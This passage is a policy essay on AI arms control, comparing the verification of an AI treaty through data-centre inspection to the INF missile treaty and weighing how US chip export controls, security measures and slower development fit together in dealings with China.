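Large AI data centres are at least as easy to find as missile factories, but from outside, a cluster designing medicines looks like one training a forbidden model, just as a vaccine plant can look like a weapons plant. The scanner at Votkinsk solved a similar problem for missiles, and an AI treaty would need its own way to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of a cluster.

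The missile treaty is also relevant to the objection that chip controls damage relations and make agreement impossible. When America began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They came back in 1985 and signed the treaty two years later. Pressure may have helped, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered more. Controls haven't ended the AI talks so far. The presidents met three days after BIS released the rule on rented chips and still agreed on military AI, though neither had to give up much to do so.

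### What works together

Export controls and security lengthen America's lead over China, and pacing development uses some of that lead for safety. ChinaTalk concludes that combining these measures might let America regulate without first reaching an agreement, at least for a modest slowdown.

This combination has a political weakness. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and she worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against limits. If nobody is ever willing to use the lead to slow down, export controls will accompany faster development instead of replacing it. Congress could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what size of lead would trigger longer testing.

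Inspection conflicts with security because it lets outsiders into the data centres. The two are compatible if inspectors see chips, power use and selected records but never a complete set of model weights. Faster development makes both security and agreements harder, because it gives companies less time to secure their models and gives Beijing reason to think that America wouldn't hold back even if China did.

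Export controls help an agreement in some ways and harm it in others. The November rule requires suppliers to find out who uses their chips, and inspectors would need those records. Controls also give Washington something to offer, since it could let China buy chips for data centres that inspectors monitor. That would require relaxing the controls, which many of their supporters are not prepared to do. The offer also loses value every year, because China needs fewer American chips as it makes more of its own. More of its chips will also come from factories whose output only Chinese officials can count.
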